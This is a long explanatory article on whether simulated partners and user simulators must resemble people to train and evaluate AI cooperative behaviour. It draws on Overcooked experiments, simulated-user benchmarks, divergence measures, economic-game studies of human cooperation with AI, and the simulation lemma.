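# Whether simulated agents must be human-like for training and evaluating AI social and cooperative behaviour

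## What simulated partners are used for

A simulated partner is an artificial agent that stands in for a person while developers train or test an AI system that will later interact with people. It may play a teammate in a video game, a customer on a support line or another driver at a junction. Developers use simulated partners because recruiting people is slow and expensive, and a half-trained system can harm its users. Researchers disagree about how closely a simulated partner has to resemble a person for the results to carry over to real people.

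The standard example of a result that did not carry over to human partners comes from the cooking game Overcooked. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained agents for several kitchens, including a ring in which two players block each other unless both walk the same way round. The agent practised only with a copy of itself and came to expect its partner to move in one direction during each part of the job. It scored very well with its copy, but human players had no such preference and often came the other way. The agent kept walking into them until they gave up and moved. It could make soup well, but its training had never included a partner who moved differently.

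### The game and the basic terms

Carroll and colleagues built a stripped-down version of the commercial game. Two cooks move about a grid. At every timestep each of them steps up, down, left or right, stays put, or interacts with the tile in front. Three onions go into a pot, the soup cooks for 20 timesteps, and one of the cooks puts it in a dish and carries it to the serving area. Both players then receive 20 points, whoever did the work. The aim is to serve as many soups as possible in the time allowed, which was 400 timesteps in the original experiments. The difficulty comes from the five floor plans:

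- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a separate room, one close to the ingredients and the other close to the serving area.
- Coordination Ring is the kitchen described above.
- Forced Coordination puts the ingredients and dishes on one side and the pots and serving area on the other, so neither cook can finish a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit is a long loop in which handing onions across the counter beats carrying them round.

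Later studies changed the recipes in the cooking game Overcooked but kept the basic task. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) has players cook with tomatoes. *NestRL* (2026), which treats the game as a standard benchmark for human–AI cooperation, has kitchens with three or six recipes.

In this literature, an agent is anything that observes a situation and acts on it. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, or into probabilities over the possible actions. A reward is a number the agent receives for what happens, such as the 20 points for a soup. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that adjust the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward.

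*R(π, p)* is the total reward that policy *π* earns on average with partner *p*. The best response to *p* is the policy that maximises *R(π, p)*. For a mix of partners, it is the policy with the highest average reward over the mix. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of an online course, describes the simplest way to find a best response, in which the agent tries many policies against an opponent who never changes and keeps the one that earned the most reward. This procedure does not require the opponent to behave like a person. If *p* behaves unlike the people the agent will meet, the best response to *p* may do badly with them, and more training will not necessarily help.

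### Two uses: training and evaluation

In training, the simulated partner shapes what the agent learns. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, describe this in reinforcement learning terms. The user's reaction to each reply determines the situation the assistant faces next, so the user acts as the environment's transition function, the rule that gives the probability of each next state. Carroll and colleagues built a model of a human cook into the game itself, and their agent treated the cook's moves as part of the kitchen. An agent trained this way gets no practice with situations its partner never brings about.

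During evaluation, the agent is no longer learning, and the partner's behaviour affects what the score measures. *τ-bench* (2024) tests customer-service agents, with a language model playing the customer. The agent has to draw out the information it needs, obtain authorisation and follow company policy. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the benchmark has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and an agent passes a task only if a program confirms that the final database matches the one correct outcome and that the agent's messages contain the required information. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses the benchmark to study the sim-to-real gap, the difference between results in simulation and results with real people, because the simulated customer, the agent and the automatic reward form a closed loop.

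A simulated customer can distort an assistant's score in either direction. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* that if the simulator leaves out part of the request, the assistant can appear to fail through no fault of its own. A simulator that sets out everything neatly in its first message makes the test easier than most real customers would.

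If the same model is used for both training and testing, an agent can score well by learning that model's quirks. Carroll and colleagues therefore split their recordings of human play in two and fitted a separate model to each half, one for training and one for testing. Both are human proxies, which are models fitted to human data that take the place of people. This only partly solves the problem, because the two models were built with the same method from the same pool of players. The researchers thought the training model was probably closer to the test model than to a real person.

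Tests against proxies are also an inexpensive way to screen agents before testing them with people. Strouse and colleagues used them to choose which agents to pair with people, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) also tests with proxies before human players. This screening may select the wrong agents, because proxies in Overcooked do not cover the full range of human play, according to *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023).

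### The kinds of partner and what they cost

Scripted agents follow hand-written rules. According to *MUSE* (2026), the best-known one in dialogue research is the agenda-based user simulator of 2007, which keeps the user's goals in a stack and applies rules to manage them. A designer can build a scripted agent without recordings of people and can control exactly what it does. Writing the rules is laborious, though, and much of the work must be redone when the subject changes, for example from restaurants to flights.

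Self-play uses computing time instead of a person to write the partner's rules. The agent plays with copies of itself, so its partner improves as it does. Strouse and colleagues trained their agents for a billion timesteps each, which took between three and eight days. Their human participants played 300 timesteps a minute, so a billion timesteps would take one person more than six years without a break. Real people therefore could not have been the partners in this style of training.

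A partner population is a set of different simulated partners for one agent. In Fictitious Co-Play, a version by Strouse and colleagues, 32 agents first learn separately, each playing with a copy of itself and starting from a different random point, so that they can settle into different habits. The researchers keep three snapshots of every agent (untrained, half-trained and fully trained), which gives 96 partners of varying skill. They then freeze these partners and train a new agent as the best response to the whole set. This method also needs no human data, but it requires 32 training runs before the new agent's training can begin. The snapshots require no additional runs.

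Behaviour cloning trains a model on recordings of people to predict which action a person took in each situation, and the model then acts on its own predictions. Carroll and colleagues gathered about 16 games between people for each kitchen, some 18,000 timesteps, and described every situation to the model through 64 hand-chosen features, such as the position of the nearest onion. The clones sometimes froze or walked into each other endlessly, so the researchers partly scripted even these human-derived partners by adding a rule that forces a random move after three timesteps in the same place.

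Strouse and colleagues used only five games of 1,200 timesteps for each of five Overcooked kitchens. They call collecting human data onerous and expensive, and also raise privacy concerns. The complaint about expense looks overstated for Overcooked, since the 25 games would take about 100 minutes at the pace their own participants played, but it is much more plausible for conversation.

One kind of simulated partner is the simulated user, a language model that plays the human side of a chat with an assistant. The easy way to make one is to instruct a general model to act as a person. Suh and colleagues give the model a description of what the user wants, tell it that it is the human, and ask it not to be too detailed. This basic method uses no human data. Two refinements are meant to make the simulated user more realistic: opening the conversation with a real user's first message, and adding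 a randomly drawn character trait such as impatience.

A fine-tuned simulated user takes far more preparation. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, to train two models to write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. The models work from the conversation so far and a short summary of the user's goal, and they also learn when to stop. The training set had 343,951 conversations, and the larger model took 227 hours to train on four graphics processors.

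Fine-tuned simulated users are usually cheap to run once they have been trained. Gul and colleagues estimated the cost of 100 valid conversations, meaning ones in which the simulated user conveys at least 80% of the task, ends the conversation properly, avoids basic faults such as copying out its instructions, and gets past at least one of three detectors of artificial text. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, role-playing a user, cost $205.20, smaller role-playing models cost $12 to $21, and most of the fine-tuned users cost $0.11 to $2.14. Part of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the fine-tuned users comes from rejected conversations. Only 6.7% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conversations were valid, against 46.2% for UserLM-2.0, which Gul and colleagues built and trained towards much the same criteria. When invalid conversations are counted too, GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $14 per hundred and UserLM-2.0 about 5 cents,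 a difference that has more to do with the size of the models.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) notes that fine-tuned simulated users often replicate human behaviour better than role-playing ones but are harder to adapt to a new type of user or a new assistant. A developer who wants to test one particular kind of customer may therefore prefer a role-playing simulator, even if it is less lifelike.

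### Coordination, mixed motives and prosocial behaviour

What an agent has to learn from its partner depends on how their interests relate. In pure coordination the two share a goal and receive the same reward, as in Overcooked. The ring-shaped kitchen reduces to this table, with illustrative payoffs, the agent's first and the partner's second:

| | Partner goes clockwise | Partner goes anticlockwise |
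|---|---|---|
| **Agent goes clockwise** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent goes anticlockwise** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In some cooperative tasks, players can move in either direction as long as both choose the same one. Such a choice is a convention, and an agent that is excellent at the task can still fail if it follows a different convention from its partner. Researchers call cooperating with a partner the agent has never met "zero-shot coordination". They often test it with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

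In a mixed-motive situation the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation uses the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two friends want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers:

| | Friend picks Bach | Friend picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two friends want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. An agent that prefers Bach does best to give in if its friend always picks Stravinsky. If the friend always picks Bach during training, the agent does best to pick Bach too, so it never learns to compromise. In the prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by betraying the other whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both betray than if both cooperate. An agent trained with a partner who always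 cooperates learns to betray. If the partner answers betrayal with betrayal, steady cooperation can be the best policy, provided the game goes on long enough. The training partner in this game therefore affects how decently the agent behaves as well as how skilfully.

Prosocial behaviour benefits others, including when it costs the one who acts. Suppose that the agent alone decides:

| Agent's choice | Agent's payoff | Other party's payoff |
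|---|---|---|
| Help | −1 | 3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

In a single encounter, an agent that maximises its own payoff will not help another party at a cost to itself, however lifelike that party is. It will help only if the designer includes the other party's gain in its reward, or if the relationship lasts long enough for the help to be repaid. Cooperative and prosocial behaviour overlap, since cooperating in a one-off prisoner's dilemma is also prosocial.

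### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

The question of whether simulated partners must be human-like combines several questions. For training, the strong claim is that human-like partners are necessary, meaning that no agent trained without them works as well with people as an agent trained with them. One good counterexample refutes this claim, at least for the task in question. Another claim is that human-like partners are sufficient, meaning that an agent trained with them will work well with people and needs nothing else. The table on helping is already evidence against sufficiency for prosocial behaviour, because training with a human-like partner does not correct a selfish reward.

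A more modest claim is that human-like partners are helpful. It links behavioural fidelity (how closely the partner's behaviour matches recorded human behaviour) to training utility (how well the trained agent does with its intended real partners). A proper test changes only the partner. Suh and colleagues varied the simulated user while keeping the initial assistant, the judges and the learning method fixed, then tested the resulting assistants with 283 people.

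For evaluation, the same three words apply to a different outcome, which is whether the test gives the result it would have given with real people. That result can be a ranking of assistants or a success rate. A simulated test might rank five assistants correctly and still overstate how often each one succeeds. That test would be good enough for a developer choosing between them, but not for one deciding whether the best is ready for the public.

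Whether simulated partners must be human-like may depend on their use and on the kind of behaviour involved. Partners that act nothing like people might train a good cooking agent, but the developer would still want to test it with a person or something close to one. Success in a cooking game where both players share every point also wouldn't show how to train an agent that has to bargain.

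## What it means for a simulated agent to be human-like

A simulated partner can resemble a person in at least five ways, and developers who call a partner human-like often mean only one of them. For each way, the table gives an example that resembles a person in that way but in few others.

| Likeness | What has to match | Something that has it and little else |
|---|---|---|
| Surface likeness | Observers cannot tell the partner from a person | A chat model that writes like an annoyed customer but accepts every offer, however bad |
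| Distributional likeness | The partner's actions occur as often as people's | A weighted coin that cooperates in 75% of games because 75% of people do |
| Likeness of response | The partner reacts as people would to what the AI does | A dot on a screen that gives way 20 percentage points more often when the other car slows down, as people do, but gives way too rarely overall |
| Likeness of limits | The partner's reaction time, attention and errors are like people's | A scripted cook that reacts after a quarter of a second, overlooks what is behind it and sometimes presses the wrong key, all while walking in circles |
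| Likeness of motive | The partner has wants and interests and can come to harm | A dog, which can suffer but would make a poor cook |

Some of the five follow from others. If a partner reacted exactly as people do in every situation, it would also take each action as often as they do, react as late, and make mistakes as often. The reverse is not true, because a partner can match how often people take each action overall without reacting to anything.

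It is especially hard to make a simulated agent respond as a person would during training, because an AI system that is still learning does things that nobody in the recordings ever faced. For example, an assistant might start asking six questions before it answers anything. If the data come from people whose assistants asked one question at most, they do not show when those people would have lost patience, so the simulated user's reaction is a guess.

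Unlike with other kinds of human-likeness, no record of behaviour can establish that a simulated agent has human-like motives. Training does not always require such motives. For example, a designer can give a simulated partner a payoff of 3 whenever the agent being trained helps it, and the agent can learn from that payoff even though nobody is better off.

### Hard cases

Suppose a developer tests a self-driving car against recordings of real traffic. Because people drove the recorded cars, they look right to an observer, and their actions have realistic frequencies and braking delays. But the recorded drivers were reacting to the traffic around them at the time, and the recordings cannot react to the car under test. If that car pulls out a second earlier than the original car did, the recorded driver carries on and hits it, and the test counts a crash that a real driver might have avoided.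 The test can also count a move as safe when it might not have been, because a recorded driver left a gap for somebody else and the car under test used it.

A simulated agent can match average human behaviour without resembling any individual person. If half of all players in Overcooked's ring-shaped kitchen always walked clockwise and half always walked anticlockwise, a simulated partner that picked a direction at random for each lap would match the overall frequencies but resemble none of the players. An agent trained with this partner would learn that one lap doesn't help predict the next, even though each real player always walks in the same direction. Averaging can be even worse when the action is a number. If half of drivers steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a simulated driver that uses the average steering angle hits the obstacle.

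Splitting people into groups only partly solves this. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that two people with identical demographics can hold sharply different opinions. The paper therefore gives its model some of the user's earlier messages and a summary of that user's traits.

A fluent persona that never gets confused lacks human limits. According to *UXSim* (Zerhoudi and Granitzer, 2025), language models used alone to simulate web searchers tend to pursue idealised solutions rather than behave as people plausibly would. An assistant that trains with such users gets no practice with people who misread an answer, forget what they wanted or give up.

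Zerhoudi and Granitzer's simulator combines a language model with simpler rule-based modules. Ten graduate students rated its search logs 4.1 out of 5 for human-likeness, against 1.9 for a purely rule-based version. However, the logs also contained the simulator's written "thoughts", which may have impressed the students more than the searching did. The simulator scored 0.521 on a scale from 0 to 1 for predicting which results real searchers had clicked, and a specialised click model scored 0.507. Zerhoudi and Granitzer also expected a simulator that reasons more like a person to complete more tasks. Task completion is a doubtful sign of human-likeness in general, since people often fail at searches, but it makes more sense in their experiment, where success meant saving the same documents as the original user.

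### Measuring the likeness of actions

When there are only a few possible actions, a common measure of distributional likeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If people choose action *a* with probability *P(a)* and the simulated partner chooses it with probability *Q(a)*, the divergence is

*D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · log₂( P(a) / Q(a) )*

where the sum runs over all the actions. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows as they move apart. Suppose that at a certain junction 80% of drivers give way and 20% drive on, while the simulated driver does each half of the time. Then

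*D = 0.8 · log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28 bits.*

The result is the average evidence each human action gives that it came from a person rather than the simulated driver. Ten independent actions would give 2.8 bits on average, equivalent to odds of about seven to one.

The direction of the comparison matters. If the simulated driver always gives way, *D(P‖Q)* is infinite because the term for driving on has a zero in the denominator. That is harsh but reasonable, because an AI system that trains with this driver never meets the 20% who drive on. Swapping *P* and *Q* gives a divergence of only 0.32 bits, so a developer who used that direction could easily miss that a fifth of human behaviour is absent.

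Kullback–Leibler divergence cannot detect the faults in the hard cases if the developer computes it from overall frequencies. Recordings of 100 drivers, 80 of whom gave way, have a divergence of zero, and so does the cook who picks a direction at random. The measure comes closer to likeness of response if the developer computes it separately for each situation, for example after the other car has slowed down or after the cook has walked one lap clockwise, but this works only for situations that occur in the data. A partner with a low divergence may still be a poor one to train with.

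### Measuring the likeness of text

Conversation has too many possible replies for anyone to tabulate their frequencies. Perplexity gets around this by using the probabilities that a language model gives to text that a person really wrote. The model works through the text token by token, a token being a word or part of a word. If *q(wᵢ)* is the probability it gives to token number *i* after reading everything before it, the perplexity over *N* tokens is

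*exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln q(wᵢ) ).*

If a model gives the three tokens of a short message probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, which means it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity has a floor because people are unpredictable, and on a logarithmic scale the distance above that floor is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Perplexity therefore measures distributional likeness for text, but it does not measure what happens when the model writes several messages and has to continue from its own mistakes.

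A forced-choice Turing test measures surface likeness. A judge sees a real reply and a simulated one and has to pick the one the person wrote. If judges pick the simulated reply half the time, they cannot tell the two apart. The result depends on how good the judges are and how much of the conversation they see.

Wang and colleagues turned this test into a training method. They began with a small language model, Qwen3-8B, and trained it to imitate real users. From that starting point they trained three versions with different rewards. One earned its reward for giving the real reply a high probability, which amounts to lowering its perplexity. Another earned it for covering the same content as the real reply. The third received a "Turing reward" from a much larger language model, which saw both replies and rated from 1 to 7 which of them was more likely to be the user's. With *s* as that rating,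 the reward is

*(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.*

The cap at 5 removes any gain from seeming more human than the human, which the researchers had seen happen in early trials.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the results on chatbot conversations and Reddit discussions, and rated the version with the Turing reward hardest to tell apart from real users. Rewarding similar content brought the replies closer to what users had said, but did not make them significantly harder to tell apart from real users' replies than plain imitation did. Much larger general models were hardly better than the untrained small one, because they wrote long, hedged replies that sounded like an assistant.

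The researchers then recruited 360 human judges and collected 600 judgments for each version on each kind of text. They left out the version trained on probability, which had done worse with the model judge. These are the shares of judgments in which people took the simulated reply for the real one:

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49% | 41% |
| Imitation, then reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
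| Imitation, then Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

The human judges only partly agreed with Claude. On Reddit, the reward for similar content seems to have helped considerably, and it did as well as the Turing reward. On chat, imitation alone had already reached 49%, almost the 50% at which a simulator is indistinguishable from a person. The 57% means that people picked the simulated user more often than the real one, by more than the margin of error of about five points. Wang and colleagues count the higher figure as an improvement, but a simulator at 57% is, in a sense, easier to tell from a person than one at 50%. It may have learned what people expect a person to sound like. Wang and colleagues treat the human results as a check on broad trends, especially for Reddit, which the judges found harder.

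A simulated user can also sound like the person it imitates but express different opinions. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *HUMANLM* that models trained to imitate users' replies matched their tone well but often took the opposite position. A developer who asked such a simulated user about a new feature could get a convincing complaint even though the real user liked it.

Their alternative, HumanLM, is trained with rewards for both its replies and its descriptions of the user. Given a post and a profile of the user, the model describes the user's beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and way of communicating. A judge model scores these descriptions against what the user wrote. The baseline that Wang and colleagues adapted from this work rewards only similarity to the user's real reply, so their comparison does not test the full method.

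Wu and colleagues tested HumanLM with 111 participants, who first answered questions about themselves for a profile. Each participant replied to a Reddit post and then rated how similar three simulated versions were to that reply. HumanLM's version was the most similar in 41.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% for the same base model without the extra training and 27.9% for a model rewarded only for its final reply. Chance would give each model about 33%. HumanLM's advantage in similarity ratings over each of the other two models was statistically significant.

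The evidence on naturalness is weaker. Participants rated 76.6% of HumanLM's replies quite natural or better, against 72.1% for the base model, but the paper reports no significance test. It also gives two different figures, 55.9% and 68.6%, for what appears to be the same share of replies that participants found mostly similar or nearly identical to their own. On the paper's larger benchmark of online comments, reviews, emails and chats, HumanLM averaged only 13.2 out of 100 for agreement with the real replies. This was the best result among the models compared, but HumanLM was still a poor guide to what a particular person would say.

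The test with 111 participants measures likeness of response only narrowly, by how well a model predicts a person's reply to a fixed post. A developer training an assistant would also need to know how that reply changes when the assistant behaves differently. Composite scores such as the User-Sim Index combine several measures, but they are still limited by the data they use.

### Like whom?

All of these measures compare a simulated partner with some group of people, so the result depends on which group is chosen. The relevant group is the target population, meaning the people or agents that the trained system will meet, under the conditions in which it will meet them. Those conditions often include people knowing that they are dealing with a machine.

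*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this knowledge changes behaviour. Across nine experiments, nearly 2,000 people in the United States played economic games for small sums, each against either an anonymous person or an AI. In the Trust game, the first player can either end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses either 70 points each or 100 points for themselves and none for the first player.

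In the first set of experiments, the AI was in effect a weighted coin. The researchers recorded how often people cooperated in each role and made the AI cooperate at the same rate. It therefore had distributional likeness by construction. These are the shares of participants who cooperated:

| Game | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, as second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
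| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, final choice | 43% | 22% |

In the game of Chicken, a player gains by defecting if the other cooperates, but both do worst if both defect. In the Stag Hunt, the only game in the table without a significant difference, a player whose partner cooperates earns most by cooperating too. In the Reciprocity game, which the researchers designed, a player makes the final choice after the partner has taken a risk that could not bring the partner any extra gain.

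Karpus and colleagues concluded that people were ready to exploit machines they expected to be cooperative. Among second players in the Trust game, 79% had expected a human partner to cooperate and 83% had expected an AI partner to, so distrust does not explain why they treated the two differently. People who exploited a kind partner in the Reciprocity game reported much less guilt when that partner was an AI.

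The evidence is much stronger for the Trust game than for the prisoner's dilemma or Chicken. In those two games the differences were significant in one-sided tests, with *p*-values of 0.028 and 0.025, but both would be about 0.05 in two-sided tests. Four of the nine experiments repeated the Trust game and Chicken with other descriptions of the AI, including one in which it earned money for an institution. People still exploited it in the Trust game, but in Chicken they cooperated more than before, which the researchers attributed partly to greater caution during the pandemic.

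A simulated second player for the Trust game that perfectly matched people's behaviour towards other people would still diverge from the behaviour of people who face an AI by a little over half a bit. That is about twice the divergence of the simulated driver who gives way half of the time. An AI system that trained with this player would learn to trust people too much.

The effect also depends on the country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compares 600 people in Japan with the earlier American participants in the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. In the Trust game, 66% of Japanese second players cooperated with a person and 56% with an AI, which was not a significant difference. Cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma were almost the same for both kinds of partner. Japanese participants who exploited an AI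 rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. The paper describes exploitation as absent in Japan, which is a little too strong because the study could have missed a small effect. There is better evidence that exploitation is weaker in Japan than in the United States.

Other researchers have found ways to remove the gap. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues had nearly 2,000 people play a repeated game in which players contribute to a common pool. Letting players both reward and punish one another eliminated the gap between partners they believed were human and those they believed were machines, but neither rewards nor punishments were enough alone. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), 1,152 people could talk to selfish, cooperative or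 fair AI agents before playing. Only the fair agents, which sometimes broke their promises as people do, drew as much cooperation as a human partner.

Conversation may be enough to get people to cooperate with newer models at high rates. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Without communication, participants cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. A single chat before the game raised this to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it to 85%. With a chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, although the difference was only marginally significant.

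Participants cooperated at similar rates with a person and with the AI, but they seemed to use different strategies. Among those facing a person, 40% seemed to follow Tit-for-Tat, which means starting with cooperation and then copying the partner's last move. None seemed to follow it against the AI, where the most common strategy was to always cooperate. Anwar and Georgalos caution that the two strategies are hard to tell apart when hardly anyone defects. If the difference is real, a simulated partner built from games between people would cooperate about as often as people facing the AI, but it would retaliate more readily than they do. It would therefore match them better on distributional likeness than on likeness of response.

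Researchers also disagree about what people expect from machines. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports on five games in which people cooperated less when they knew that ChatGPT was making the decisions. They expected it to be self-serving, contrary to what Karpus and colleagues found in 2021. For groups that contain both people and AI, *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) attributes cooperation to how the members behave rather than to which of them are machines. People can also change their strategy when they play against machines. Schneier's *Human Trust of AI Agents* quotes the abstract of a laboratory study of a guessing game, won by whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the group's average. People chose lower numbers against language models than against other people, which brought them closer to the ideally rational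 choice of zero.

A developer can still use recordings of people interacting with each other, but the risk varies with the situation. In Overcooked, both cooks share one score, so neither gains by exploiting the other. The Stag Hunt result suggests that people might cooperate with an AI cook about as willingly as with a human one, though they might coordinate with it differently. Bargaining is closer to the Trust game, so recordings of people bargaining with each other could be seriously wrong about how they would bargain with an AI. Recordings of people talking to chatbots avoid part of the problem, but they can become outdated as the chatbots change.

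Human likeness is the wrong target for simulated agents if the AI system will mostly meet other AI systems, as when a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's. Studies that Anwar and Georgalos review found that language models cooperate substantially more than people in a range of social dilemmas. One found that GPT-4 rarely forgave a single defection and ignored the chance that the game would continue, which strongly affects how much people cooperate. In Anwar and Georgalos's own experiment, GPT-5.2 almost never defected first, but it punished defection for longer than people did. A buyer's agent that had practised only with human proxies would be unprepared for this behaviour, so its developer would do better to train it against the models it will face. Those models change with every release, so the developer would also have to keep replacing the training partners.

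## The case that training partners must behave like people

The main argument for human-like training partners is about conventions. It applies to tasks in which both parties share a goal, and it runs as follows:

1. An agent that trains with simulated partners learns a best response to those partners.
2. Many shared-goal tasks have several conventions, and an agent that follows one of them does badly with a partner who follows another.
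3. The rules and rewards of a task do not reveal which convention people use.
4. An agent can therefore learn people's convention only from data about people.

Simulations in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) support the two claims about conventions. Ten simulated drivers moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each goal they reached and losing 5 for each collision. In some of the 20 training runs the drivers all learned to keep left, and in others they all learned to keep right. A driver did well among the drivers it had trained with but scored lower in a group that kept to the other side. The scoring favoured neither side, so longer training would not have helped.

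A game can have thousands of possible conventions. In another of their games, a speaker uses one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks is the goal. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark a different symbol, and speakers and listeners from separate training runs could not understand each other.

Self-play can also fail to find a convention. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's version of the Stag Hunt, a player gets 1 point for stepping on a plant, and both players get 5 points if they step on the stag at the same time. Agents that trained together never learned to hunt the stag, because hunting earns few points while the partner is still bad at it. If people in this game hunt together, an agent trained by self-play is a poor partner for them.

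These claims support the need for human data less strongly than they appear to. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained drivers by self-play with a bonus for matching recorded actions from the group the driver would join. Twenty recorded actions, two from each of the ten drivers, were enough to guide training to the correct side of the road. The same 20 actions were far too few to train a driver by behaviour cloning, so the training partners cannot have been close copies of the real group. They mainly had to keep to the correct side. For ordinary traffic, a developer could skip the recordings and write that rule into a scripted agent. The argument shows that training requires some information about people's convention, but not that partners must behave like people in general. An agent might also learn to recognise a partner's convention during play, which is why Strouse and colleagues use varied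 partners.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested their agents only with other trained agents, all of which had settled on a convention. Carroll and colleagues object that people may not have settled on one, because they play imperfectly. If so, a few observations may not be enough, and the developer needs a model of how people play.

### Why competitive games are different

Self-play has produced agents that beat human experts at Go without practising with a person. The argument from conventions does not apply here because Go is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

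In game theory, a convention is one of several equilibria of a game. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A two-player zero-sum game can have several equilibria too, but all of them give the same guarantee. If *v* is the value of the game, an agent with an equilibrium strategy *π* earns

*R(π, p) ≥ v for every opponent p.*

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that picks each move with probability one third breaks even on average against anyone, so it needs no data on how people play to avoid losing. Such data could still help it do better than break even. Against someone who always picks rock, it could win every round by playing paper.

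That guarantee does not hold when the players share a goal. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with two small games. In the competitive one, the agent chooses a branch where a perfect opponent would hold it to 3 points, and it gets 7 if a human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, it chooses a branch where a perfect partner would earn them both 8 points, but a human partner's mistake leaves them with 1, the worst result in the game.

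The video games Dota and Capture the Flag provide apparent counterexamples. In both, agents trained through self-play or similar methods have done well in teams with people. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these agents may have contributed individual skill rather than coordination. That is plausible, since one member who is good enough at fighting can win such games for the team.

### How much likeness the agent needs

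A simple example shows how accurate a human model has to be. Two people meet in a corridor and choose a side at the same time. Each earns 1 if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, and 0 otherwise. Suppose 90% of people always choose right and 10% always choose left, and an agent meets each person once.

| Training partner | Side the agent learns | Average reward with people |
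|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Either, by chance | 0.5 |
| A model in which 60% choose right | Right | 0.9 |
| A model in which 45% choose right | Left | 0.1 |
| A scripted agent that always chooses right | Right | 0.9 |

The self-play figure is an average over training runs. Half of the runs produce an agent that earns 0.9, and the other half produce one that earns 0.1.

The model that chooses right 60% of the time is a poor likeness of people, who do so much more often, yet the agent it trains is as good as any agent can be in this game. A model's likeness to people matters only where it changes the best response, which here happens when the model chooses right 50% of the time. Models at 51% and 49% are almost equally unlike people, with Kullback–Leibler divergences from people of 0.51 and 0.55 bits. But the agent trained with the first earns 0.9, while the agent trained with the second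 earns 0.1. The scripted agent has an infinite divergence because it never chooses left, and it still trains the agent perfectly well.

The scripted partner would be a worse choice if the agent being trained could see the other person coming and react. The agent would then need practice with people who keep left, which the script never provides. Real tasks contain many choices of this kind, and a developer rarely knows where the best response changes. A more accurate model of people gives some protection against unnoticed errors that would change which response is best.

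### How errors add up over time

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds how much damage an inaccurate model can do. Suppose that in every situation that arises, the model's probabilities for the partner's next action are off by at most *e* in total variation, meaning that the probability it gives any set of actions differs from the true one by at most *e*. Suppose also that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and the game lasts *H* steps.

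The reward at step *t* depends on the partner's first *t* actions. Each action adds at most *e* to the chance that the simulated game has departed from the real one, so the expected reward at step *t* is off by at most *t·e*. Adding up all the steps gives a limit on the error in the predicted return, the total reward that the model leads a developer to expect:

*error ≤ e·(1 + 2 + … + H) = e·H·(H + 1)/2.*

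For *e* = 0.01 and *H* = 10, the prediction is off by at most 0.55 out of a possible 10. For the same *e* and *H* = 200, the limit is 201, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 200 anyway.

The formula follows from a more general one in Lobel and Parr (2024), *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, which also improves on it. When *e* is 0.01, the term *t·e* exceeds 1 after 100 steps, although no probability can. Lobel and Parr instead keep track of the chance that the two games have not yet parted, which is at least (1 − *e*)*ᵗ* after *t* actions. The limit becomes

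*error ≤ Σ (1 − (1 − e)ᵗ), summed from t = 1 to H.*

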